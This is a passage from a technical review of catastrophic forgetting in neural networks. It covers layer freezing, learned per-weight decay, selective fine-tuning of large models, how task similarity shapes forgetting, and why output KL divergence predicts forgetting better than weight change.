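| CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 41.6 | 40.7 | 41.7 |
| CUB-200, 20 tasks | 37.2 | 34.3 | 36.4 |

If the accuracies are right, freezing caused the least forgetting on four of the six benchmarks, and the adaptive rule caused more forgetting than the full update on three. The adaptive rule's advantage on CIFAR-100 and CUB-200 would then come entirely from learning each new task better. The accuracies and the forgetting figures may come from different sets of runs, which would make the forgetting figures difficult to interpret.

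### Whether freezing helps more when tasks are close

The two modified datasets are He and colleagues' test of the closeness claim. Sharing classes between tasks should make them more alike and corrupting images should make them less alike, so freezing should gain ground in the first case and lose it in the second. Using the reported figures, the benefit of freezing over a full update was:

| Images | Reduction in forgetting | Gain in average accuracy |
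|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.88 | 1.11 |
| CIFAR-100, shared classes | 1.61 | 0.45 |
| CUB-200 | 0.10 | −0.83 |
| CUB-200, corrupted | −0.75 | 0.07 |

Forgetting changes as predicted in both pairs. The theory also predicts that freezing generalises better when tasks are close, but average accuracy changes in the opposite direction in both pairs. He and colleagues discuss only the forgetting results.

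Each method's result comes from only three runs. The reduction in forgetting grows by 0.73 points in the first pair (standard error about 0.4) and shrinks by 0.85 points in the second (about 0.3). Accuracy falls by 0.66 points in the first pair (standard error about 0.2) and rises by 0.90 points in the second (about 0.4). These standard errors assume that the runs are independent. The evidence against the claim is therefore about as strong as the evidence for it.

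It is also unclear whether sharing classes between tasks or corrupting images changed the distance between tasks in the sense the theory requires, because He and colleagues never measured distances between weights. When tasks share classes, later training includes more images of the old classes, which would reduce forgetting whatever the parameter distance. Forgetting with the full update also fell, from 24.84 to 22.45 points. Corruption makes images harder to classify as well as less alike. It may also require different low-level features, which would put a network with frozen early layers at a disadvantage.

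### Which layers to freeze

The rule from He and colleagues sets how many blocks to freeze, but it also matters which layers are frozen. *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* examined this in 2020 with three types of image network, each trained on five CIFAR-10 classes and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task.

In one experiment, the researchers froze layers from the input upwards while the network learned the second task. Freezing the lowest few layers made little difference to second-task accuracy. In another, they trained the whole network on the second task, then restored some layers to their values from the end of the first. Restoring the highest layers, excluding the output layer, recovered much of the lost accuracy on the first task, while restoring the lowest layers recovered far less.

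They also trained a linear classifier to recognise the first task's classes from the network's internal activations after it had learned the second task. The residual network's own accuracy on the first task fell from 77.1% to 59.2% after it learned the second, but the linear classifier reached 75.9%. It reached only 42.0% on activations from an untrained network, so the high score was not simply due to the large number of activations. The other two types of network gave similar results, although DenseNet recovered only to 80.2% from an original 86.9%.

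These findings suggest that freezing the early layers does little harm to learning the new task but also prevents little forgetting, because the new task requires little change in those layers. Most of the forgetting comes from changes in the higher layers, which the new task probably does require. This may be why Pandey saw forgetting in BERT fall sharply only after freezing more than about 95% of the model. However, *Does Continual Learning Equally Forget All Parameters?* found some early convolutional layers to be among the most sensitive to a change of task.

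Freezing can also be temporary. A new output layer starts with random weights, and its large initial errors send disruptive gradients through the rest of the network. In the 2020 study, when researchers trained only the new output layer for up to five passes through the data and then unfroze everything, the networks forgot less and learned the second task about as well.

Some weights stop changing even when no one has frozen them. *On Plasticity, Invariance, and Mutually Frozen Weights in Sequential Task Learning* (Zilly, Achille and colleagues, 2021) traces this to weight decay. If three weights in successive parts of a network affect the output only through their product $\theta_i\theta_j\theta_k$, the gradient for $\theta_i$ is proportional to $\theta_j\theta_k$. When all three are close to zero, their gradients are smaller still, and weight decay shrinks the weights faster than training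 can move them away from zero. Zilly and colleagues freed such weights before the new task by adding a small constant connection to every filter. Across ten pairs of image datasets, this raised new-task accuracy by up to about 1.5 percentage points. For example, accuracy on CIFAR-100 after training on CIFAR-10 rose from 73.1% to 74.2%. They did not measure forgetting.

### A separate decay rate for each weight

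Weight decay normally has the same strength for every weight. *Learning to Forget* (Ramesh, Lewandowski and Schmidhuber, 2026) proposes FADE, a method that learns a separate decay rate for each weight. The paper uses "forgetting" to mean discarding outdated information, not a rise in error on an earlier task.

FADE is designed for data that arrive one example at a time. In a linear model, let $\delta$ be the correct output minus the predicted one, $x_i$ the input to weight $w_i$, and $\eta$ the learning rate. The weight update is

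$$w_i\leftarrow(1-\lambda_i)\,w_i+\eta\,\delta\,x_i .$$

With a decay rate of $\lambda_i$, the weight retains what it has learned for roughly $1/\lambda_i$ steps. This is about 50 steps at a rate of 0.02, while a rate of 0.9 erases nearly everything almost immediately.

To learn the rate, FADE writes it as $\lambda_i=e^{\gamma_i}$, which keeps it positive, and tracks a quantity $g_i$ that estimates how much $w_i$ would have changed if $\gamma_i$ had been slightly higher. Before each weight update it makes two others:

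$$\gamma_i\leftarrow\gamma_i+\kappa\,\delta\,x_i\,g_i,$$

$$g_i\leftarrow g_i\max(0,\;1-\lambda_i-\eta x_i^2)-\lambda_i w_i ,$$

where $\kappa$ is the step size for learning the decay rates. Suppose that $w_i$ is positive. More decay would have made it smaller, so $g_i$ is negative, say −0.1. If $x_i$ is 1 and the prediction is too high by 0.5, then $\delta$ is −0.5 and the product $\delta x_i g_i$ is +0.05. A smaller weight would have given a better prediction, and the decay rate rises. If the prediction had been too low, the rate would have fallen.

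In a linear test with 20 inputs, only five affected the output, and every 20 steps the weight on one of them changed sign. FADE's decay rates settled at about 0.9 for the irrelevant inputs and 0.02 for the relevant ones. Without label noise, the mean squared error was 3.63 with plain gradient descent, 2.73 with the best single decay rate and 1.65 with FADE. An older method that learns a separate learning rate for each weight reached 1.49, and combining it with FADE gave the lowest error, 1.25.

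The derivation holds only for linear models, so in neural networks Ramesh and colleagues apply FADE to the final layer and train the other layers normally. They tested this on images of handwritten letters and digits in 47 classes. They randomly reassigned all the class labels every 2,500 images, 2,000 times in all. The network had to predict each image's label before learning from it.

| Method | Average accuracy |
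|---|---|
| Gradient descent, no decay | 25.8% |
| Same decay rate in every layer | 33.5% |
| Limit on the size of weights | 61.2% |
| FADE in every layer | 53.5% |
| Fixed decay in the final layer only | 80.1% |
| FADE in the final layer only | 80.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from confining decay to the final layer. Learning the decay rates adds only 0.6 points to a well-chosen fixed rate. It helps much more when the initial rate is badly wrong. Starting from a rate of 0.00001, accuracy was 53.1% with the rate fixed and 75.0% with FADE. The gain is also slightly larger when about half of the classes keep their labels, with 84.6% accuracy for learned rates against 83.0% for a fixed rate, because some weights then have to retain information for longer than others.

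This benchmark suits the method unusually well. The images never change, so the lower layers can keep their features while the final layer relearns the labels. The tasks also contradict one another, so no network could remember them all. Ramesh and colleagues measure only how well the network predicts current data. Their results therefore concern plasticity and don't show whether FADE would protect an old task that still mattered.

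### Selective updates in large models

The strongest recent evidence for freezing comes from large pretrained models. In *How To Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills?*, Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2025) studied LLaVA-OneVision, a model with about eight billion parameters that answers questions about images. They trained it on five skills in turn: identifying birds, counting objects, answering medical questions, reading text in photographs and telling the time from clocks. They measured forgetting as the average drop in score, after training on all five skills, on eight general benchmarks that were not part of the training.

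Each layer of the language model contains an attention part and a feed-forward part. The feed-forward part has input matrices, which detect features, and an output matrix, which passes the result on to later layers. These are averages over three task orders:

| Part trained | Parameters, without vocabulary | Gain on new skills | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole language model | 6.5 billion | 31.8 points | 23.3 points |
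| Feed-forward parts | 5.7 billion | 31.1 | 15.7 |
| Feed-forward input matrices only | 3.8 billion | 30.5 | 2.1 |
| Attention parts | 0.8 billion | 24.9 | 0.6 |
| Image encoder | 0.4 billion | 9.6 | 10.8 |

Freezing the feed-forward output matrices removed most of the forgetting but reduced learning by about one point. Zhu and colleagues suggest that training those matrices biases the model towards the answer format of the latest task, such as answering with numbers after learning to count.

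The number of trainable parameters is a poor predictor of forgetting here. The image encoder has about a tenth as many parameters as the feed-forward input matrices, yet training it caused five times as much forgetting. This differs from Pandey's result with BERT, where the share of frozen weights seemed to matter most, and it suggests that He and colleagues' theory optimises the wrong quantity for models of this kind.

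The pattern held in two other model families, though less clearly in LLaVA-NeXT. In that model, forgetting was 35.9 points after training the whole language model, 8.7 after training only the feed-forward input matrices and 7.7 after training only the attention parts, but both selective updates also produced about 8 points less learning than full training. In Qwen2.5-VL, training the whole language model caused 24.6 points of forgetting, while training only the attention parts slightly improved the general benchmarks and reduced learning by less than a point.

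Zhu and colleagues used one learning rate for all the language-model parts of a given model, which may have exaggerated the advantage of freezing. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, show how much this setting can matter in full updates of a seven-billion-parameter language model. On a task that involved calling software tools, a lower learning rate and smaller batches reduced new-task accuracy by 1.0 point but kept performance on a set of older abilities 9.3 points higher. On chemistry questions, settings chosen only for new-task accuracy raised that accuracy by 2.2 points and lowered performance on the older abilities by 7.1 points, compared with settings chosen for both.

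Lowering the learning rate did not always prevent forgetting without sacrificing much of the gain on the new task. On bar exam questions, a full update with the best overall settings gained 23.3 points but lost 9.9 points on older abilities. When Joshi and colleagues limited that loss to 2 points, the gain fell to 7.3. They did not test freezing, but it could help most on this kind of task.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, did vary the learning rate for each method. Their model has 1.3 billion parameters in its basic form, and they replaced one of its feed-forward parts with a memory of a million slots, of which each word or word fragment reads only a few. During training on new facts, the method updates a small number of slots and freezes everything else. It chooses them afresh for each batch by scoring every slot $i$ as

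$$\frac{\text{reads of slot } i}{\text{all reads in the batch}}\times\log\frac{B+1}{B_i+1},$$

where $B$ is a number of batches of ordinary text, here 1,000, and $B_i$ is how many of them read slot $i$. A slot that every ordinary batch reads scores zero, however useful it is for the new fact, because changing it could disturb everything else. When they left out the second factor and ranked slots only by how often the new batch read them, the model learned about as much and forgot more.

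After the model learned 1,000 trivia facts with sparse updates, its score on a separate set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 71% with LoRA and 89% with a full update. Neither LoRA nor the full update learned more of the new facts. The sparse updates used plain gradient descent while the other two methods used AdamW, a variant of Adam, but sparse updates also forgot less when all three used AdamW. Across a range of learning rates and other settings, sparse updates gave the best combinations of learning and retention.

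The advantage was smaller in a later reimplementation. Gupta, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning*, added memory layers to an existing model with half a billion parameters and trained it on medical exam questions. Sparse updates kept both measures of forgetting within about a point of the original model's scores, but raised exam accuracy by only 2.5 points. LoRA and full updates raised exam accuracy more but also caused more forgetting.

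## Whether closer tasks are forgotten less

In linear regression with independent inputs, expected forgetting rises linearly with the squared task distance. Several studies of neural networks instead found that forgetting is worst between moderately similar tasks, and that tasks with almost nothing in common interfere very little. Cao, Cheng and Shen (2026), in *Formalizing Forgetting*, mention an analysis of lazily trained networks in which forgetting increases as tasks become more aligned. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because "similar" can refer to the tasks' ideal weights, their inputs, the answers they require or the features a network has learned.

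### Experiments that found a peak

*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* began with two conflicting results on whether similar tasks cause less forgetting. When a network learned to tell two animals apart, such as deer and dogs, it forgot less if the next task was another pair of animals than if it was planes and cars. But when a network first learned deer, dogs, ships and trucks together, training on cats and horses generally made it forget the deer and dogs more than the ships and trucks.

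The 2020 study's explanation is that similarity depends on what the network has learned as well as on the images. A network trained only on animals hasn't learned to represent vehicles differently, so it uses many of its animal features even for planes and cars. A network trained on both represents them separately, so later training on new animals changes its vehicle features very little.

To vary the similarity between the tasks gradually, the researchers blended each new image with an old one and blended the labels in the same proportion. The network forgot most at intermediate blends. This pattern may not appear without the "other" category of assorted images that the researchers had added to the old task, which encouraged the network to represent unfamiliar images differently.

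They found a similar pattern with CIFAR-100's broad categories. A network learned six of them, including medium mammals, small mammals and large carnivores, and then trained on the same six with different species of medium and small mammals. Of the four unchanged categories, the network forgot large carnivores the most. Bears and leopards look more like the new mammals than clocks and bottles do, but the network still has to label them differently from those mammals.

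Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021), in *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, reproduced the peak in a model simple enough to analyse. A small "teacher" network generated the correct outputs for each task, and a single "student" network learned to reproduce them. Each teacher had one hidden unit. The student had two, enough for both tasks, and separate output weights for each task. The teachers' input weight vectors had equal length, and the cosine of the angle between them determined how similar the tasks were.

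Forgetting was greatest when the cosine between the teachers' input weights was intermediate, even though the distance between those weights grows steadily as the cosine falls. Lee and colleagues (2021) suggest that the student can use one hidden unit for each teacher when the teachers are unrelated, and that correlated teachers are harder to separate.

Similarity helped students learn the new task at first, but after long training only those with nearly unrelated teachers had learned it fully. The others stalled, although they would have learned it from random weights. Reinitialising can therefore be better for learning a related task, which doesn't happen in linear regression without label noise when the tasks' ideal weights are close.

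Which tasks cause the least forgetting also depends on when forgetting is measured. In simulations of much wider networks, identical tasks caused the least forgetting by the end of training, but tasks with unrelated features and identical output weights caused the lowest peak during training. Training on a nearly identical task can cause a large error that later training corrects.

### Why unrelated inputs do little harm

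*Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting* explains the peak with a network whose features stay fixed after the old task, so that only the last layer trains. Its output is

$$f(x)=\sum_\mu \theta_\mu\,g_\mu(x),$$

where $g_\mu(x)$ are the features of input $x$ and $\theta_\mu$ are the last layer's weights. One gradient step on a new example $x'$ changes the output for an old example $x$ by

$$-\eta\left(\sum_\mu g_\mu(x)\,g_\mu(x')\right)\frac{\partial L}{\partial f(x')} .$$

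The sum in brackets measures how much the two examples' features overlap. If it is zero for every pair of old and new examples, the old outputs never change, however far the weights move. The researchers confirmed this by rotating the new task's features until they were perpendicular to the old ones. The last layer's weights changed a great deal, but the old predictions stayed the same. But overlap alone doesn't cause forgetting. Two identical tasks overlap completely, yet training has little to change because the old weights already give the right answers.

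A linear model with one example per task shows both effects. Suppose that it has learned to output 1 for an input $x$ of length 1, starting from zero, so its weights equal $x$. The new task requires the same output for another input $x'$ of length 1, and $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the inputs. The model's output for $x'$ is $c$, so training adds $(1-c)x'$ to the weights. This changes the old output by $c(1-c)$, and forgetting is

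$$c^2(1-c)^2 .$$

The factor $1-c$ is the correction needed to solve the new task, and $c$ is the share of that correction that carries over to the old task's output. The smallest weights that solve the two tasks are $x$ and $x'$, so the squared distance between them is $2(1-c)$.

| Cosine between inputs | Squared task distance | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.06 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
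| −0.5 | 3 | 0.56 |
| −1 | 4 | 4 |

Forgetting peaks when the two tasks' inputs have a cosine of 0.5, disappears when they are perpendicular, and climbs steeply as they become opposed. A study can therefore find either a peak or a steady rise, depending on whether its least similar tasks are unrelated or contradictory. In *Sequential Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting in Differentiable Resistor Networks* (2026), the second task ranged from a copy of the first to its complete reversal. Forgetting was greatest at the reversal, and a task halfway between caused much less because it acted as a compromise.

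The resistor study also compared the two tasks' gradients, as He and colleagues' adaptive rule does. The gradients pointed in increasingly opposed directions as forgetting rose, but the cosine between them was less stable for intermediate tasks, partly because one gradient can be very small near a compromise solution. The paper treats gradient overlap as a local sign of conflict, not a full theory of forgetting.

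### How spare parameters change the curve

*The Joint Effect of Task Similarity and Over-Parameterization on Catastrophic Forgetting* (Goldfarb, Evron and colleagues, 2024) extends this kind of analysis to tasks with many examples. Both tasks have the same labels, but the new task's inputs are the old inputs, partly rotated. The rotation acts on a fraction $\alpha$ of the model's $p$ dimensions, chosen at random, so the tasks are identical at $\alpha=0$ and least similar at $\alpha=1$. This setup imitates benchmarks that scramble an image's pixels.

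The model trains to convergence on each task in turn. Forgetting is the rise in error on the old training examples, averaged over random rotations and divided by a factor that removes the scale of the data. The formula gives the worst case over all sets of old inputs. If the model has vastly more weights than the inputs have independent directions, forgetting is

$$\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^2 .$$

This is the one-example formula with $c=1-\alpha$, so forgetting peaks at 0.0625 when half of the dimensions rotate. If the model has exactly as many weights as there are independent input directions, forgetting rises linearly as $2\alpha$.

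The distance between the tasks' smallest exact solutions follows the same path in both cases. Rotating the inputs rotates the solution with them, and the expected squared distance is $2\alpha$ times the solution's squared length. Task distance therefore predicts forgetting exactly when there are no spare weights and fails badly when there are very many. Goldfarb and colleagues' full formula gives these values for large models between the two extremes:

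| Weights per independent input direction | $\alpha=0.25$ | $\alpha=0.5$ | $\alpha=0.75$ | $\alpha=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.061 | 0.071 | 0.119 |
| 100 | 0.036 | 0.061 | 0.037 | 0.010 |
| No limit | 0.035 | 0.063 | 0.035 | 0 |

Even with ten weights per direction, forgetting rises all the way to $\alpha=1$. The peak appears only with far more spare capacity, because only then is a randomly rotated input almost certain to be nearly perpendicular to all the old ones. With $p$ weights, two random directions have a typical cosine of about $1/\sqrt p$, which is 0.71 for two weights and 0.03 for 1,000. In a small model, a random new input is therefore likely to overlap with an old one or partly oppose it.

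Goldfarb and colleagues then trained networks on handwritten digits and letters, scrambling only a central square of each image. With 400 units per hidden layer, forgetting was worst when the square was 16 to 24 pixels wide, out of 28, and lower when the whole image was scrambled. This may be partly because the outer pixels are mostly blank, so scrambling the whole image moves ink into inputs that the old task hardly used. In much narrower networks, with 20 units for digits and 40 for letters, the peak was less pronounced, and intermediate and complete scrambling were about equally harmful. The theory predicts a change in this direction, but forgetting in the narrow networks did not rise as clearly and steadily as in the linear model.

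### Similar inputs that need different answers

Scrambling pixels changes the inputs but keeps the labels. In many real task sequences, the inputs stay similar and the labels change, as when a classifier must learn new labels for images that resemble the old ones. Hiratani (2024), in *Disentangling and mitigating the impact of task similarity for continual learning*, separates these two kinds of change in a linear model. In each task, a few hidden variables generate both the input and the correct output of every example. The correlation $\rho_a$ measures how similarly the two tasks map these variables to inputs, and $\rho_b$ measures the same for outputs.

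If there are far more inputs than hidden variables and the model has learned the old task perfectly, forgetting is

$$\rho_a^2\left(\rho_a^2-2\rho_a\rho_b+1\right),$$

on a scale where all-zero weights have an error of 1. When the outputs match completely ($\rho_b=1$), this becomes $\rho_a^2(1-\rho_a)^2$, the same peak that Goldfarb and colleagues found. When the inputs match completely ($\rho_a=1$), it becomes $2(1-\rho_b)$, which rises steadily as the required outputs diverge. Both sides of the dispute are special cases of one formula.

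Differentiating the formula with respect to $\rho_a$ shows that the peak exists only if $\rho_b$ is above about 0.94. For less similar outputs, forgetting keeps increasing as the inputs become more alike. At $\rho_b=0.5$, for example, it rises from 0.19 when $\rho_a$ is 0.5 to 1.0 when the inputs match completely. This could also explain why some researchers found that more aligned tasks interfere more.

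Hiratani tested the predictions on scrambled digits with a nonlinear network, using a short numerical code for each digit as the target output. The network retained the old task well when only the pixels changed, but when only the outputs changed, it ended up worse on the old task than before any training. The peak at moderate input similarity appeared when the outputs nearly matched, but became a steady trend after long training.

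The table compares the studies by what they vary and what they hold fixed. It includes the 2022 linear regression study by Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, where forgetting is worst when the two tasks' input directions differ by 45 degrees.

| Model | What varies | What stays fixed | Result as tasks become less alike | Measure it supports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Ideal weights of the new task | Input distribution, size of the old task's weights | Steady rise in forgetting | Task distance |
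| Hiratani, same inputs | Required outputs | Inputs | Steady rise | Task distance |
| Evron and colleagues | Input directions | Ideal weights | Peak at 45 degrees | Input overlap |
| Goldfarb and colleagues, many spare weights | Inputs | Labels | Peak | Input overlap |
| Goldfarb and colleagues, no spare weights | Inputs | Labels | Steady rise | Task distance or input overlap |
| Lee and colleagues (2021) | Teachers' input weights | Input distribution, length of those weights | Peak | Feature overlap |

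Lee and colleagues' result is the hardest to explain with a linear model, because both tasks have the same input distribution. Their student network can change its features and use different hidden units for different tasks, which a linear model can't do. Overlap between learned features is probably the more general measure of task similarity, but it depends on the network and its training history, so an engineer can't calculate it from the datasets alone.

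### What feature overlap means for freezing

In *Features are fate*, Tahir, Ganguli and Rotskoff (2025) used deep linear networks to study when features learned on an old task help with a new one. The network first learns the old task perfectly from unlimited data, then trains on $n$ examples of the new task, each with $d$ inputs and noise variance $\sigma^2$. The ideal weights for the two tasks have length 1 and differ by an angle $\theta$.

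With suitably small initial weights, training on the old task leaves only one useful feature, the direction of that task's ideal weights. Frozen training keeps this feature and retrains the last layer, so it can only rescale the old solution. For large $d$, its expected error on the new task is

$$\sin^2\theta+\frac{\sigma^2+\sin^2\theta}{n-2}.$$

The first term is the part of the new task that lies outside the old feature, which no amount of data can remove. Like the errors of the frozen block in He and colleagues' model, that part also acts as label noise, which gives the second term. A fresh start has no such limit on what it can learn, but it has to estimate all $d$ weights. For $\gamma=n/d$ below 1, its error is the same as in single-layer regression:

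$$\frac{(1-\gamma)^2+\gamma\sigma^2}{1-\gamma}.$$

Without noise, and with many examples, frozen training and a fresh start do equally well when $\sin^2\theta=1-\gamma$. With half as many examples as inputs, they tie at 45 degrees, and freezing is better at smaller angles. With a tenth as many, freezing is better up to about 72 degrees. How close the tasks must be for freezing to help therefore depends on the amount of new data. Label noise favours freezing, because the frozen network fits only one number.

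A full update has the fresh start's error plus

$$(1-\gamma)(1-2\cos\theta),$$

again for $\gamma$ below 1. As in the single-layer model, it is better than a fresh start when the angle is under 60 degrees. Experiments with two-layer linear networks agreed with the formulas. They give these new-task errors without noise and with many examples:

| Examples per input | Angle | Frozen | Full update | Fresh start |
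|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 30° | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 60° | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.1 | 90° | 1.00 | 1.80 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 60° | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 90° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

Freezing beats the full update on the new task only when $\cos\theta$ is below $1-2\gamma$, so it has the advantage when the tasks are further apart. He and colleagues' claim would suggest the opposite for new-task error.

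Tahir and colleagues did not calculate forgetting, but it can be derived from the same model if both tasks use one output layer. Frozen training ends at $\cos\theta$ times the old solution, so forgetting is $(1-\cos\theta)^2$. With the full update, forgetting averages $2\gamma(1-\cos\theta)$. Freezing therefore causes less forgetting exactly when $\cos\theta$ is above $1-2\gamma$, which is also when the frozen network learns the new task less well.

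For both methods, old-task and new-task error add up to $2(1-\cos\theta)$, the squared task distance. This follows from Pythagoras's theorem, because the line from the old solution to the final weights meets the line from those weights to the new solution at a right angle. In this model, freezing can't lower the total error and can only move error from one task to the other. Closeness favours freezing if the aim is to protect the old task, and a full update if the aim is to learn the new one.

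Angle and distance are interchangeable here only because both solutions have length 1. The frozen network could learn any multiple of the old solution perfectly, even its exact opposite. Tahir and colleagues use this point to show that distances between datasets need not predict how well features transfer. If two tasks have the same inputs and outputs given by functions $f$ and $g$, plus noise, the KL divergence between their data is

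$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x)-g(x))^2\right]}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Choosing $g=-kf$ with a large enough $k$ makes the KL divergence as large as one likes, yet both functions need exactly the same features. The theorem's similar claim for the Dudley metric can't be right, because that metric never exceeds 2, but the KL example is enough to show that a large distance doesn't rule out useful transfer. However, a very small KL divergence at a fixed noise level does mean that the old function is nearly correct for the new task.

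Tahir and colleagues found a similar trade-off in two-layer ReLU networks. They removed some hidden units from the old task's teacher, so the new task needed features the network had not learned. The more features were missing, the less new data training from scratch needed to beat training with frozen features. With larger datasets, the missing part of the function predicted this threshold well.

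### Recent tests on nonlinear networks

The newest direct evidence for a steady rise comes from Cao and colleagues. They trained networks on six tasks in turn, with one pass through 2,500 images per task, and varied how much the last task differed from the first. These are averages over five runs:

| Difference between first and last task | Forgetting, scrambled digits | Forgetting, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
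| 0% | −0.6 points | 22.4 points |
| 40% | 4.5 | 23.7 |
| 100% | 5.5 | 26.5 |

For digits, the percentage is the share of pixels whose positions differ between tasks, and for CIFAR-100 it is the share of classes the tasks don't share. Forgetting rises in both columns, but three levels are too few to rule out a peak. Goldfarb and colleagues found a peak when they scrambled squares 16 to 24 pixels wide, or roughly 33% to 73% of the pixels, and Cao and colleagues tested nothing between 40% and 100%. Most of the forgetting in the CIFAR-100 test probably came from the four tasks between the first and last, since it was already 22.4 points when those two had the same classes. More overlap also means more training on the old classes, as in He and colleagues' test with shared classes.

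The paper's theory can't settle the question either. It gives upper limits on forgetting in which the distance between two tasks' solutions never has a negative weight, so a larger distance never lowers the limit. Actual forgetting can be below the limit, however, and may still decrease as the distance grows. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that such limits can't capture a peak in forgetting.

Masip and colleagues instead studied the features inside the network. In their simplified model, a feature is a direction in a layer's activations, and training on a new task changes only the features that the new inputs activate. Tasks with separate features therefore cause the least forgetting, and forgetting is worst when both tasks activate the same feature but use it in conflicting ways. However, weight decay shrinks unused features even when the new task has no other effect on them, and in simulations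 with several layers, some forgetting occurred even between tasks with separate features.

They also tracked individual features in a small vision transformer as it learned five pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, with a separate output layer for each pair. The most important features of each task stayed active on later tasks, but their contribution to the correct answer changed considerably. Only the first two tasks used their shared features in much the same way, and those features grew stronger during the second task. In this network, different classes of photographs came closer to sharing conflicting features, which is harmful, than to using separate features, which is safe. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from four runs of one small model and the method for identifying features is approximate.

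## Whether weight change or output change predicts forgetting

After a network trains on a new task, an engineer can measure how far its weights moved or how much its outputs changed. Researchers disagree about which measure better predicts forgetting.

The disagreement mixes three claims. The first is that weight change causes forgetting, which is true but almost trivial, because a network with the same weights gives the same answers. The second is that the size of the weight change sets an upper limit on forgetting, which is true under some conditions, such as those of the curvature bound. The third, which is the disputed one, is that weight change predicts forgetting across training methods, so that if two methods teach a network the same new task, the one that moves the weights further causes more forgetting. The second claim doesn't imply the third, because actual forgetting can be far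 below the limit.

### One network trained in five ways

Shenfeld and colleagues compared supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate answers from another source, with reinforcement learning, in which it produces its own answers and is rewarded for correct ones. They used both methods to teach a three-billion-parameter language model mathematics, chemistry and the use of software tools, and to teach a robot-control model to pick up a can. At equal accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved much more of the models' older abilities.

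To look for the reason, they built a version small enough to train many times. They first trained a three-layer network on 500 handwritten digits and 500 pictures of clothing. Any even label counted as correct for an even digit, and any odd label for an odd digit. They then trained the network on digits alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on clothing.

Each digit has several correct labels, so networks can be equally accurate and still give very different outputs. One supervised version labelled every even digit 0 and every odd digit 1. Another chose at random between 0 and 4 for even digits and between 1 and 5 for odd ones. Two reinforcement-learning versions rewarded any correct label, and one of them also penalised changes in the outputs. The fifth version was supervised and used specially calculated labels. Each version gave about 500 results across different learning rates and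 stages of training.

Shenfeld and colleagues then modelled forgetting as a quadratic function of each measure of change. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the function accounts for.

| What changed | Measure | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs on the new task | KL divergence, from old outputs to new | 0.96 |
| Outputs on the new task | KL divergence, from new outputs to old | 0.93 |
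| Outputs on the new task | Total variation (half the summed absolute change in probabilities) | 0.80 |
| Outputs on the new task | Euclidean distance | 0.56 |
| Weights | Squared change, weighted by importance to the old task | 0.58 |
| Weights | Spectral norm (the most that the change can stretch any input) | 0.58 |
| Weights | Summed absolute change | 0.34 |
| Internal activations | Euclidean distance | 0.55 |
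| Internal activations | Summed absolute change | 0.52 |

KL divergence predicted forgetting best by a clear margin, even though it was measured on digit images and the forgetting was measured on clothing images. But the Euclidean distance between outputs did slightly worse than two of the weight measures, so not every measure of output change beats every measure of weight change. The table omits the plain Euclidean distance between weights, which is the distance moved in the linear regression formulas, so the experiment doesn't show how well that distance would have predicted forgetting.

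The result for importance-weighted change is surprising, because the curvature argument suggests that this measure should work well. The full importance matrix for this network would have nearly 290 billion entries, so the researchers probably used only its diagonal, as elastic weight consolidation does. The diagonal ignores how changes to different weights combine, which is a likely reason for the result. The weights may also have moved too far for the curvature approximation to hold.

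They also tested whether reinforcement learning forgets less because it changes fewer weights, as earlier work had suggested. Few weights had appeared to change because a low-precision number format rounded small updates to zero. With a more precise format, the updates were no longer sparse, and the models performed just as well.

### What KL divergence measures

If the old network gives outcome $i$ the probability $p_i$ and the new network gives it $q_i$, the KL divergence from old to new is

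$$\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i}.$$

Suppose that a network can label an image of an even digit as 0, 4 or 1, and that the first two labels are correct. Three ways of training raise its accuracy on this image from 90% to 99%:

| Network | Label 0 | Label 4 | Label 1 (wrong) | KL divergence from the old network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0 |
| New, same ratio of correct labels | 66% | 33% | 1% | 0.14 |
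| New, nearly always 0 | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.96 |
| New, nearly always 4 | 1% | 98% | 1% | 2.33 |

All three new networks are equally accurate. The KL divergence is lowest for the one that removes wrong answers without changing the relative probabilities of the correct ones, and highest for the one that now almost never gives the answer it used to give most often.

Reinforcement learning tends towards the low-divergence solution because it learns from the network's own answers. Of every 90 correct answers from the old network, 60 are 0 and 30 are 4, so rewarding correct answers keeps the ratio at two to one. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges to the perfectly accurate solution with the lowest KL divergence, under conditions that neural networks don't generally meet. Their theorem is about the divergence from new outputs to old, but the divergence from old to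 new is the best predictor of forgetting. In the example, keeping the ratio minimises both for a given accuracy.

Supervised fine-tuning trains a network towards whatever labels it is given, which allows a more direct test. For each image, the researchers calculated which correct labels would change the network's outputs least. In the example, these "oracle" labels would be 0 two thirds of the time and 4 one third of the time. Supervised training on them caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. When the researchers trained another network to imitate one that had learned by reinforcement, it forgot roughly as little as its teacher. The protection therefore comes from what the network learns to output, which methods other than reinforcement learning can also teach.

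The oracle experiment is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the outputs deliberately, but doing so also changed the weight updates. In the example, the first gradient with respect to the scores is about seven times as long when every label is 4 as when the labels follow the old ratio. Low-divergence labels may reduce forgetting partly because they produce smaller or less harmful weight changes, so the experiment doesn't show that weight changes are irrelevant.

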